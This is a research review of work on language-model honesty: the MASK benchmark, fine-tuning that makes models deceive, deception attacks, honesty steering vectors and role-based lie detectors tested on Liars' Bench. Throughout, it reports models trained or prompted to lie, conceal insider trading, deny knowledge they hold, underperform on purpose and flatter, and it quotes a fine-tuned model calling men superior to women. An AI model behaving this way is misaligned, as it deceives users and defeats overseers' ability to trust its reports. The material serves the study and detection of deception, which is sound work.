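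Two checks suggest the benchmark's labels are fairly reliable. Ren and colleagues scored 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of the role it had been playing and asked it whether its earlier answers were true. Its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

In some scenarios, MASK asks no neutral questions because the prompt already contains the facts, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has information about harmful substances in a product but tells a customer that the product is healthy. Without the neutral questions, a model that merely overlooked the information could also count as lying.

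### Honesty after training on wrong answers

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of code, maths and medical advice that Chen and colleagues had released with their work on persona vectors. Each dataset has a correct, a subtly wrong and a severely wrong version. Hu and colleagues then tested the models on three of the six kinds of MASK scenario: supplied facts, disinformation and statistics.

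On supplied facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on wrong maths. The corresponding scores for medical advice were 55.1 and 38.0. On disinformation, the score was 71.2 after training on secure code and 36.8 after training on insecure code.

These gaps overstate the damage from wrong answers, because training on correct answers made the model more honest. The original Llama scored 47.8 on supplied facts. Training on wrong maths lowered its score by 13.5 points, and training on wrong medical advice lowered it by 9.8. Severely wrong financial and legal advice lowered Llama's score further, to 15.0 and 11.7, and two Qwen models trained on such advice also fell well below their original scores.

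The results for disinformation are much less consistent. Training on wrong maths made Llama more honest there, and the Qwen models show larger reversals. The table gives each model's honesty score after training on correct data, then after training on severely wrong data.

| Model | Training subject | Supplied facts | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 43.1 → 53.3 | 44.8 → 48.0 |
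| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 62.8 → 36.5 | 47.2 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medicine | 74.5 → 32.5 | 85.6 → 98.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Code | 35.4 → 28.5 | 33.6 → 16.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | Maths | 37.6 → 20.1 | 36.8 → 88.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Medicine | 19.8 → 27.0 | 75.2 → 100.0 |

The 19.8 in the last row may be a misprint, since the paper gives exactly the same figure for that model's score on statistics.

A model that lies about supplied facts two-thirds of the time but almost never spreads disinformation probably hasn't become honest on the disinformation test. It may have stopped producing the kind of text the test needs. Training on short medical answers could make a model bad at writing a propaganda article, and an answer without a clear false claim isn't a lie under MASK's rules. Correct medical advice alone raised Qwen2.5's score on that test from 44.1 to 85.6, so most of the increase can't come from the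 errors. Wrong answers might also make a model's beliefs less stable, which would turn some lies into cases of "no belief".

Scores on statistics are even harder to interpret because harmless fine-tuning also lowered them sharply. Qwen2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 9.4 after fine-tuning on correct maths, and to 2.1 after fine-tuning on severely wrong maths.

### Deceptive reasoning and small doses of bad data

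DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios, measures deception differently. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with its belief but the final answer contradicts that belief. The scenarios cover sycophancy, deliberate underperformance and other strategic behaviour.

Llama was deceptive in 22.16% of cases after training on correct medical advice and in 34.46% after training on severely wrong advice. This is a relative increase of about 55%, although the paper describes it as "nearly 35%". The increase over the original model's rate of 26.94% is 28%. More severe errors did not always lead to more deception. The rate was 31.61% after training on subtly insecure code and 26.79% after training on severely insecure code. After secure code it was 24.67%, about two points lower than after severely insecure code, a difference of roughly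 four answers in a test of this size.

Hu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical advice into 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction data. Llama's honesty score on supplied facts was 62.8 after training with no bad data, 50.4 with 1% and 33.9 with 20%. The original model scored 47.8, so 1% bad data cancelled most of the gain from ordinary training.

Llama's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad data: it was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 23.5% with 20%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. In Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.3% as the share of bad data increased to 20%. With a different set of ordinary examples, it was about 25% with no bad data and ranged from 19.2% to 25.4% with bad data, without a steady rise.

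*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, concludes that 1–5% contamination is enough to cause dishonesty in other subjects. The scores on supplied facts support this when compared with those of a model trained on clean data, but the deception rates do not consistently support it.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the fall in honesty. Llama scored between 69.5% and 70.2% on a broad knowledge test after training on the mixtures that Hu and colleagues tested for ability, compared with 69.8% after training only on ordinary data.

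### Wrong answers as practice in lying

These wrong answers are already close to lies, as is the insecure code that first produced emergent misalignment. A capable model can often solve the maths problem it is given, so training it to write a wrong answer teaches it to assert what it represents as false. If the model later lies about a product, dishonesty has spread from one subject to another, which can happen without a link between lying and malice.

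Models trained on wrong answers also became less likely to say they couldn't answer unanswerable questions. That fits a habit of always giving an answer, which may involve no knowledge that the answer is false.

A better experiment would be to train a model on misconduct that contains no falsehoods and then test it on MASK. Hunter's profanity model would be a good candidate, because its training answers were rude but helpful. If such a model lied more, the case for a shared direction would be stronger.

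Hu and colleagues came somewhat closer to this in a simulation of therapy. Llama played the therapist, while another model played the users and rated their satisfaction. Some simulated users were "biased", such as someone with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start drinking again. The researchers then trained Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 36.5% when all were. A therapist can indulge a harmful wish without saying anything false. However, learning to tell people what they want to hear is close to learning sycophancy, so this experiment doesn't fully separate dishonesty from other misconduct either.

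### False trivia and offensive answers

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning commercial models to mislead users and then measuring their toxicity. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly. This definition excludes errors caused by gaps in the original model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still represents the correct answer.

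The first experiment showed that deception can stay mostly within one subject. Each training set had 1,500 questions and answers, of which 300 were misleading and came from a single subject, such as geography or music. After training, GPT-4o gave deceptive answers to 64.7% of questions on that subject and 3.0% of questions on the others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were 58.2% and 4.9%. The accurate examples in the other subjects apparently taught the models not to mislead there.

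For the toxicity test, they trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to random trivia questions, with no toxic examples. They gave each model 150 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each prompt and kept the most toxic one. An automatic classifier scored the prompt and reply together from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. When asked to comment on the importance of feminism, the fine-tuned Gemini wrote that men are superior to women.

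Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models generalised from false facts to distorted norms. This would fit a direction shared by dishonesty and other misbehaviour, but a simpler explanation is that the models learned to answer every question wrongly. Many of the prompts ask the models to explain a difference between social groups, and wrong answers to such questions are often offensive. The classifier would then label those answers toxic.

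The style of the answers could also have contributed to the increase in toxicity scores. In the first experiment, fine-tuning taught the models to answer very briefly, and the toxicity test scored each reply together with its prompt. A long, careful reply dilutes a provocative prompt more than a single blunt sentence does. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, so the increase includes any effect of learning to give short trivia answers. Training the same models on 100 correct answers instead would show how much of the increase came from the false ones.

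### When two behaviours change together

Even if these problems were solved, an increase in both lying and cruelty would not show whether they share a direction. Suppose lying depends on a direction d and cruelty on an orthogonal direction c. Fine-tuning that shifts the activations by 3d + 3c would make the model both more dishonest and more cruel. Subtracting 3d would remove the extra dishonesty but leave the cruelty unchanged. If both behaviours depended on one direction, subtracting the shift along it would remove the increase in both.

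Fine-tuning can also increase dishonesty separately from other misbehaviour. After GPT-4o learned to cheat on coding tests, it became more likely to bluff but not openly malicious. We can therefore learn more from intervening on honesty alone than from another fine-tuned model that misbehaves in several ways.

### An honesty vector from confessions and cover-ups

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made such an intervention on Llama 3.3 70B. They computed an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model has done something wrong. In each scenario, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes its failure, such as missing a security flaw during a code review. The user affected by the failure then asks about it.

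Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction, which tells the model either to report the failure truthfully or to deflect. The researchers collected the model's own answers to both versions and averaged the activations over each answer. They then used the weights of a logistic-regression classifier as the direction. In Llama, this direction was close to a simple difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers.

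This is a better contrast than "an honest person" against "a deceptive person", because the role and the misconduct stay the same and only the willingness to disclose changes. But it captures more than lying. Unlike MASK, it treats omissions as dishonest. Its honest answers also accept blame and give a wronged user what they need, while its dishonest answers protect the speaker at the user's expense. The vector could therefore include some concern for the user or willingness to take responsibility.

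### Three ways to apply the vector

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that already look honest. Herbster and colleagues compared this with two rules that change a token only if it falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. Let p be a token's position along the honesty direction and t the boundary. The number α sets the strength in each rule:

- **Uniform steering** adds α times the gap between the average honest and dishonest positions.
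- **Target steering** moves any token with p < t to the average honest position plus α standard deviations.
- **Mirror steering** moves any token with p < t by 2α(t − p), so a token far below the boundary moves further than one just below it.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, honest answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and dishonest answers average −3. At α = 1, uniform steering moves one token from −2 to 4 and a second token from 1 to 7. Target steering at α = 0 moves the first token to 3, and mirror steering at α = 1 moves it to 2. Both leave the second token at 1.

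The settings that worked best were much stronger, with α = 4 for uniform and mirror steering and α = 36 for target steering. In the example, these would move the first token to 22 under uniform steering, 21 under target steering and 14 under mirror steering, all far beyond the average honest answer. Pushes this large matter when interpreting side effects. If the honesty direction had a cosine of only 0.2 with a direction for good character, a push of 20 towards honesty would still move the activation by 4 towards good character.

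All three steering rules raised honesty in new cover-up scenarios. Without steering, the model's average honesty score was 24 out of 100 when it was instructed to deflect and 93 when it was instructed to be truthful. With the instruction to deflect still in place, steering raised the score to 75 with the uniform rule, 77 with the target rule and 62 with the mirror rule. On MASK, the same settings raised the score from the original model's 53.6% to 77.1%, 81.2% and 75.5%, respectively.

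Steering also lowered Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 78.9% with mirror steering and to 65.8% with target steering. Uniform steering lowered it by about 13 points. Activations from ordinary text in Llama often lie near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so target steering greatly changes even answers that contain no deception. Mirror steering barely moves tokens close to the boundary. In Qwen3.6 27B, target steering caused almost no loss of accuracy.

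### More honest but still misaligned

Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it emergently misaligned. They steered it with the vector they had computed from the original model.

| Measure | Original model | Misaligned model | With target steering | With mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
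| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning had lowered MASK honesty by 10.1 points, and target steering raised it by 33.2. The same steering recovered only 15.7 of the 53.5 points (29%) that the model had lost on mean alignment. Mirror steering recovered a similar share and removed about half of the misaligned answers, compared with about two-fifths for target steering.

The vector appears to make any model it steers more honest, without undoing the effect of fine-tuning. When steered, the misaligned model scored almost as high on MASK as the original, with 79.4% against 81.2% for target steering and 74.6% against 75.5% for mirror steering. Differences this small mean little, because the unsteered original scored 53.6% in one experiment and 56.3% in the other.

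Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, but their result shows only that the old vector still works. If fine-tuning had turned the honesty direction by 60°, a push along the old vector would still move the activations half as far along the new direction, which could be enough because the pushes were strong. Recomputing the direction in the misaligned model and measuring the angle between the two would show whether it rotated.

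### Separate honesty or general good character

The results suggest that honesty is substantially separate from other good conduct. If lying and malice depended on the same direction, steering that made the model much more honest than the original should have removed most of the malice, but the steered model still gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the questions. Many of those answers may be sincere, such as those expressing a wish for power.

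The two measures are not perfectly comparable. The original model already lied often under pressure, so steering could raise its honesty well above the starting point, but its alignment score was already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. MASK prompts also press the model to deceive someone, whereas emergent misalignment appears without such pressure. If the vector works partly by making the model resist bad instructions, that effect would raise the MASK score but do little in the misalignment test. The gap between the two results would then make the vector look more specific to honesty than it is.

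The fall in misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8% is still unexplained. Damage to the model's abilities is unlikely to be the main cause, because mirror steering caused less damage than target steering and removed more of the misaligned answers. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help rule out a general disturbance as the cause.

One explanation is that the vector opposes bad conduct in general, as well as dishonesty. This could happen because its dishonest examples all come from a malicious instruction to hide a failure from the person it affected, and the researchers chose the layer and strength that best counteracted that instruction. Including scenarios in which lying protects the user and honesty harms them would help remove the more general component.

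But the fall could also occur if the vector affected only honesty. Some misaligned answers probably involve deception, such as advice to mislead a business partner or a false claim that an investment is safe. Making the model honest would remove some of these without changing its general tendency to cause harm. Researchers could test this by counting deceptive and openly malicious answers separately before and after steering. A fall only in deceptive answers would suggest separate directions, while an equal fall in both would suggest a shared component.

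The other applications of the vector don't show which of these explanations is right. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to their crewmates, Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute this to honesty because they say neither kind of steering measurably harms the model's abilities. Their own test results contradict this for target steering in Llama, so the 80% figure is more trustworthy. But impostors that had become kinder or less willing to attack might also lose more often, even if they lied just as much.

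In AuditBench, an investigating agent tries to find hidden behaviours that a model has been trained to have but won't admit to. The agent found 83% to 91% of them with the new steering vector, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The vector was derived from confessions and cover-ups, so this task is close to what it was built for. The result is strong evidence that the vector increases disclosure, but the discovery rate doesn't measure whether the model also became less cruel.

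Herbster and colleagues already have most of what a direct test would need. They computed a non-toxicity vector by the same method as the honesty vector, using system prompts that tell the model either to abuse people or not to. At layer 26, where the honesty vector also works best, the non-toxicity vector raised Llama's non-toxicity score under an abusive prompt from 19.6 to between 79.0 and 85.0. The test would apply the honesty vector under the same abusive prompts to see whether the model becomes less insulting, and the non-toxicity vector in the cover-up scenarios to see whether the model confesses.

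## Detecting lies with directions built from deceptive roles

Herbster and colleagues kept the model's role fixed and varied only whether it confessed. Researchers have also varied the role, by having a model play deceptive and honest people. They then use the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for detecting lies. If lying depends on a wider representation of bad character, this direction should detect kinds of lies that weren't used to make it. In three of the four models in the largest test, role directions detected such lies better than ordinary probes trained on one kind of lie. But when lies and honest answers used the same words, role directions mostly did no better than random ones. They seem to respond more to how deceptive characters talk than to what the model believes.

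### How fifteen roles become a lie detector

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars start from the idea that a language model infers what kind of character is speaking and continues the text in that character. Anthropic similarly compares a language model to an actor who can play a huge range of characters, one of which is the AI assistant. If one internal state for a deceitful character shapes many kinds of lies, a direction for that state should detect lies that a narrowly trained probe misses.

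Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive roles, including a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a plausible denier, and seven honest ones, including an archivist and a fact checker. Each role answered ten questions about disclosure under two versions of its instructions. One question concerns what to tell a colleague who is taking over a project when earlier warnings reflect badly on you. The researchers averaged the activations at layer 14 over the tokens of each answer, then over all of a role's answers, which gave one vector per role. The lie detector is the direction

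d = (mean of the eight deceptive role vectors) − (mean of the seven honest role vectors)

A new response's score is z·d, where z is the average of its activations. A higher score means the response looks more deceptive. No step needs examples labelled as lies.

The first principal component of the role vectors also cleanly separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones. This is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the roles to be opposites in this respect. It is more informative that the default assistant was close to the honest roles, because this means d points partly away from the assistant. As with the Assistant Axis, a high score could partly mean "unlike the assistant".

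These roles deceive mainly by omission, and their answers need not contain any lies. For example, a character may explain candidly which warnings he would leave out of a handover. If d still detects outright lies, it must capture something broader than asserting a falsehood.

It did detect deception on five datasets without any training. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on only the top three principal components of the role vectors. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

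The researchers repeated the method with five sycophantic roles, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five opposites, such as a critic and a sceptic. When they combined all the roles into one harmful-behaviour axis, probes transferred better between many of the deception and sycophancy datasets. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done worst. The component hypothesis predicts a shared axis like this. But honesty is part of the sycophancy contrast as well as the deception contrast. The people pleaser is described as putting validation ahead of accuracy, and the critic as putting honest assessment ahead of agreement.

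### Liars' Bench

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B and three other models. They tested it on Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote themselves. It defines a model's belief much as MASK does. Two of the seven datasets come from models fine-tuned to lie. The other five are:

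- **Convincing game:** the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as whether it is human.
- **Insider trading:** the model conceals that it traded on inside information.
- **Instructed deception:** the model makes false claims about the world because the prompt encourages it to.
- **Harm-pressure choice:** the model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly.
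- **Knowledge report:** the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it does know.

The knowledge report is the hardest dataset for ordinary probes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a logistic-regression probe on it at two depths in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The AUROCs were 0.14 and 0.13, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on examples from the dataset scored 0.94 and 0.95. The activations therefore distinguish the lies, but along a different direction from the one that works elsewhere.

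This dataset is relevant to general misbehaviour because the lie is arguably the better-behaved answer, since a model that claims not to know something hazardous is being cautious. A detector that tracked bad conduct instead of lying might rank the lies as more virtuous than the honest answers, as these probes did. A simpler explanation is that most of the lies are short denials of knowledge, and a scrupulous person also says "I do not know". Some labels may also be wrong, since Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report label noise in the harm-pressure data.

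At the layer that Liars' Bench uses, the original role direction also tended to score honest responses above lies on the knowledge report in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.148. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles. Four know the answer and deny it, including a feigned novice and an amnesiac witness. Three really don't know, and three know and say so. The widened direction contrasts 12 deceptive roles with 13 honest ones. Because the researchers designed the new roles after seeing this failure, the knowledge report is not a blind test of them.

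### Transfer to other kinds of lies

Al Zami and colleagues measured transfer by training each detector on one dataset, testing it on the others and averaging the AUROCs over all combinations. They used the five datasets above and a set of paired honest and deceptive instructions. For a fixed direction, training only determines which end counts as lying. The table gives the results at Llama's middle layer.

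| Detector | Transfer, all six datasets | Transfer without the knowledge report | AUROC on the knowledge report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.584 |
| Original roles | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.593 |
| Widened roles | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.912 |
| Flatterers against critics | 0.663 | 0.936 | 0.167 |
| Original roles plus flatterers and critics | 0.690 | 0.919 | 0.381 |

The ordinary probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on, so their weakness is in transferring to other datasets. To test whether any contrast between roles would work as well as the widened direction, Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from those released with the Assistant Axis and split them into groups in many different ways. The median transfer score of these random contrasts was 0.524, and only 2.5% of them scored above 0.828. The widened direction scored 0.916, so its performance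 depends on contrasting deceptive roles with honest ones.

This control doesn't rule out similarity to the assistant as the explanation, because a random split usually puts assistant-like roles on both sides. A better control would be to build a direction by contrasting the random roles most like the assistant with those least like it, and check whether that direction detects lies.

The ten added roles may not explain much of the improvement either. When the direction was widened with random roles instead, the average benchmark score improved as much about one time in six. With the knowledge report left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets together also scored about the same as the widened direction (0.915 against 0.917). Training on a varied collection of lies may therefore be another way, besides using roles, to find what different lies have in common.

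In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on reports that conceal insider trading. A probe that used the full activations scored 0.706. They had a language model describe each of the top 100 principal components of the training data and judge which would generalise, and a probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881. This is further evidence that restricting a probe to abstract contrasts can improve transfer even if the model has no direction for character. Using fewer directions is not enough by itself, since Al Zami and colleagues found that probes confined to three random directions scored 0.504 on transfer, close to chance.

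### A direction with no liar in it

The direction built from the contrast between flatterers and critics uses no spin doctor or feigned novice. Without the knowledge report, it still transferred better than any other direction in the comparison, at 0.936 against 0.917 for the widened roles. It detected lies about insider trading with an AUROC of 0.985, although flattery has little to do with trading. This favours a wider axis, since there is no obvious reason why a direction for false assertion alone would separate a cheerleader from a tough-love mentor.

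However, the flatterer direction's lead depends almost entirely on one dataset, the convincing game, where it scored 0.998 and the widened direction scored 0.912. Both directions average about 0.92 on the other four datasets. The convincing game asks the model to win someone over, so warm and eager language could explain the flatterer direction's higher score there.

Another possible explanation is that the flatterer direction detects lies because the critics are more truthful than the flatterers, as the critics' role descriptions emphasise honesty. Contrasting flatterers who give accurate praise with critics who give unfair criticism would test this explanation.

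Another candidate is deference. A yes-man does what people want, and many of the lies in Liars' Bench come from a model doing what its prompt encourages. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many existing probes respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, a model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish deceptive from honest instructions even when the experimenters inserted a reply that stated no answer. A detector can therefore score well by picking up traces of the prompt in the activations, whether or not the reply is a lie.

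The joint axis that improved results for Mahadik and Skapars has mixed effects in the larger model. Adding the flatterers and critics to the original roles raised transfer from 0.880 to 0.919 when the knowledge report dataset was excluded, but lowered it from 0.832 to 0.690 when it was included. The drop is large because the joint direction scored below 0.5 on the knowledge report, so training on it reverses the direction's sign and therefore its rankings on every other dataset.

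### Lies and honest denials in the same words

The knowledge report also shows how much a role direction can gain from wording. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A detector that simply looks for a denial scores

(1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000)/2 = 0.916

without reading any activations. The widened direction scored 0.912. A direction made only from the ten new roles flagged 88% of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, but also 95% of the honest denials.

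Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The original roles scored 0.715 and the widened roles 0.721. Both scores were within the range of 1,000 random directions, the middle 95% of which reached as high as 0.733. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, so a direction that responds to the subject of a question may separate the two groups by chance.

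This control also helps to explain why the flatterer direction ranked the knowledge report the wrong way round. Among identical replies, its AUROC was 0.686, so it tended to score the lies slightly higher. It should have scored them lower if the reversal on the full dataset happened because lying was the well-behaved choice. The reversal probably comes from wording instead, perhaps because a plain "I do not know" sounds more like a critic than a flatterer.

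A direction for what the model knows did better. To make it, the researchers used 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question and computed

k = (mean activation when the model knows the answer) − (mean activation when nobody can know it)

k scored 0.793, above the random range. The reply is the same in both groups, so its wording cannot explain this result. A detector of beliefs should separate the groups, since a denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

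The evidence for k is still modest. The 95% confidence interval for k's score runs from 0.728 to 0.852, so the lower end is within the random range. The known and unknowable questions also differ in style, and a classifier given only their text tells them apart 95% of the time. An ordinary probe at the same layer scored 0.779, and its difference from k was not statistically significant.

A second test used a version of Llama fine-tuned to know a user's gender and deny knowing it, so both the lies and the honest answers were denials. The direction k, rebuilt inside the fine-tuned model, scored 0.861, just above the random range, while the widened role direction scored 0.547. k scored only 0.440 in the corresponding Mistral model.

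### Qwen and Mistral

The next table compares the four models at their middle layers. The last four columns cover lies and honest denials that use matching words, and the last of these gives the upper end of the random range.

| Model | Transfer, widened roles | Transfer, ordinary probe | Original roles | Widened roles | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
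| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.810 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.746 | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.453 | 0.559 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |

In Qwen, the widened direction transferred worse than the ordinary probe. Al Zami and colleagues first suspected that Qwen was playing its roles poorly, because a judge rated only 28% of its answers as fully in role, compared with 69% for Llama. Moving the role instructions into the user's message and telling the model to stay in character raised Qwen's share to 69%, but transfer barely changed, at 0.469. Most of the failure comes from the knowledge report. Without it, the new direction scored 0.674 and the ordinary probe 0.608.

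The original roles may fail on Qwen's knowledge report because Qwen represents deceit differently when it plays a spin doctor than when it is the assistant, but the cause is unknown. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the character a model is playing changes how it encodes the same trait and how well probes work.

The choice of layer also matters. The widened direction reached 0.852 in a later layer of Qwen, but the researchers found that layer only by looking through the results. In Gemma, transfer was 0.921 at the middle layer but 0.425 three layers earlier. Results from a single layer can therefore greatly overstate or understate a role direction's reliability.

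Mistral is the exception to the finding about wording. Its original role direction scored 0.784 on identical replies, above the random edge of 0.755. This comparison is the largest of the four, with 494 lies and 729 honest denials. None of the original roles pretends to be ignorant, so the direction was not built from denials of knowledge. In this model, it may reflect something about concealment beyond the words of the reply. However, the lies and honest denials answer different questions. Gemma's result is weak evidence either way because its comparison contains only 34 lies.

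### Steering towards the deceptive roles

Al Zami and colleagues also tested whether the widened direction changes what Llama does. They used 27 scenarios in which the prompt gives the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. They steered the model by adding a vector along the direction at every token, with 30% of the activation's length. A reader who did not know which answers were steered scored each one 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

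The average score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, or from the equivalent of 13 full disclosures to about five and a half. The original role direction had the same effect. Two random directions gave scores of 0.48 and 0.52, and the direction from an ordinary probe lowered the score only to 0.39. Pushing towards the honest roles raised the score to 0.61, but the lower end of the confidence interval for this change was zero.

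Steering with the direction made the model more secretive, which is better evidence for a link with deceitful conduct than any detection score. But the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, and the researchers think the effect may work through the roles' style of speaking. The test was also small, with only one answer per scenario, all read by a single AI assistant.

A direction can work well for detection without working well for control. Marks and Tegmark found this for truth directions, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports the same for deception. The steering test also didn't measure any other misconduct, so it can't show whether pushing Llama towards secrecy also makes it cruel.

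### Manner, character or belief

A direction that measured belief would flag any statement that contradicts what the model thinks is true, whoever is speaking. The identical replies suggest that role directions don't do this, except perhaps in Mistral. Characters who sincerely believe something false provide another test, and von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 of them, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even if the character believes it. When they placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

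A direction that measured character should fail this test too, because an astronomer who sincerely insists that the Sun circles the Earth does not resemble a spin doctor. It would also miss a case that Al Zami and colleagues mention, in which the model deceives the user by playing a character who really is ignorant and never lies.

The existing results best fit the idea that the directions represent a manner of speaking. The directions tracked the words of a denial, and steering with them changed how the model talked. Character may still play a part, since random roles transferred much less well and the flatterer direction detected lies about insider trading. Manner and character are hard to separate because people infer character largely from manner, and a language model learns both from the same text.

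Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector that responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying can still help with auditing, but that claims about what a model believes need much stronger evidence. They found that detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie. The median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 for models trained to hide something; guessing would score 0.50. Role directions have not solved this problem. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, most of them from models trained to deceive, the widened direction averaged 0.705, compared with 0.784 for an ordinary probe.

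Even if role directions measure character, they may measure only a narrow part of it. Spin doctors, flatterers and feigned novices all choose what they say for its effect on the listener. A direction for that habit would cover more than lying but much less than bad character, because none of the roles is violent or sadistic. Researchers could build a direction that contrasts cruel characters with kind ones, all of them truthful, and test it on Liars' Bench. If it detected lies better than random role contrasts do, that would be evidence for a general misbehaviour direction.

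## What overlap means for interventions aimed only at honesty

If a dishonesty direction is partly a general misbehaviour direction, steering a model towards honesty should also make it kinder, less prejudiced and harder to jailbreak. Steering against related faults such as hallucination has large side effects, but they aren't consistently improvements. Such steering made Llama 3.1 8B easier to jailbreak in one study and harder in another. Developers who want to change only honesty can try to remove the shared part of a vector or limit when they apply it, but researchers have mostly tested these methods on other behaviours.

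### Side effects of steering against hallucination

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small chat models to change one behaviour and then tested them on many others. Their benchmark has 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, factual accuracy, social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgement. They report two main numbers:

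effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²), over all other datasets

Scores run from 0 to 1. If steering raises the target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If it also changes one of four other scores by 0.2 and leaves the other three unchanged, its entanglement is √(0.04/4), or 0.1. Because the changes are squared, an improvement and a deterioration of the same size raise entanglement equally. If there is a general misbehaviour direction, the other scores should improve with the target, which can only be tested by checking the change in each score separately.

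The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for steering against hallucination. Higher numbers mean more improvement for the same amount of side effects, and negative numbers mean hallucination got worse on average.

| Steering method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate a difference of means | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ablate it, then restore a typical value | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
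| Add a difference of means from multiple-choice answers | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Add the first principal component | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| Add components from random pairs, layer by layer | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The best steering method differs from model to model. Siu and colleagues say that successful steering against hallucination usually has few side effects, but they found large exceptions when steering against answers that contradict the text in the prompt. This steering moved political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Across the hallucination experiments, opinions shifted by up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

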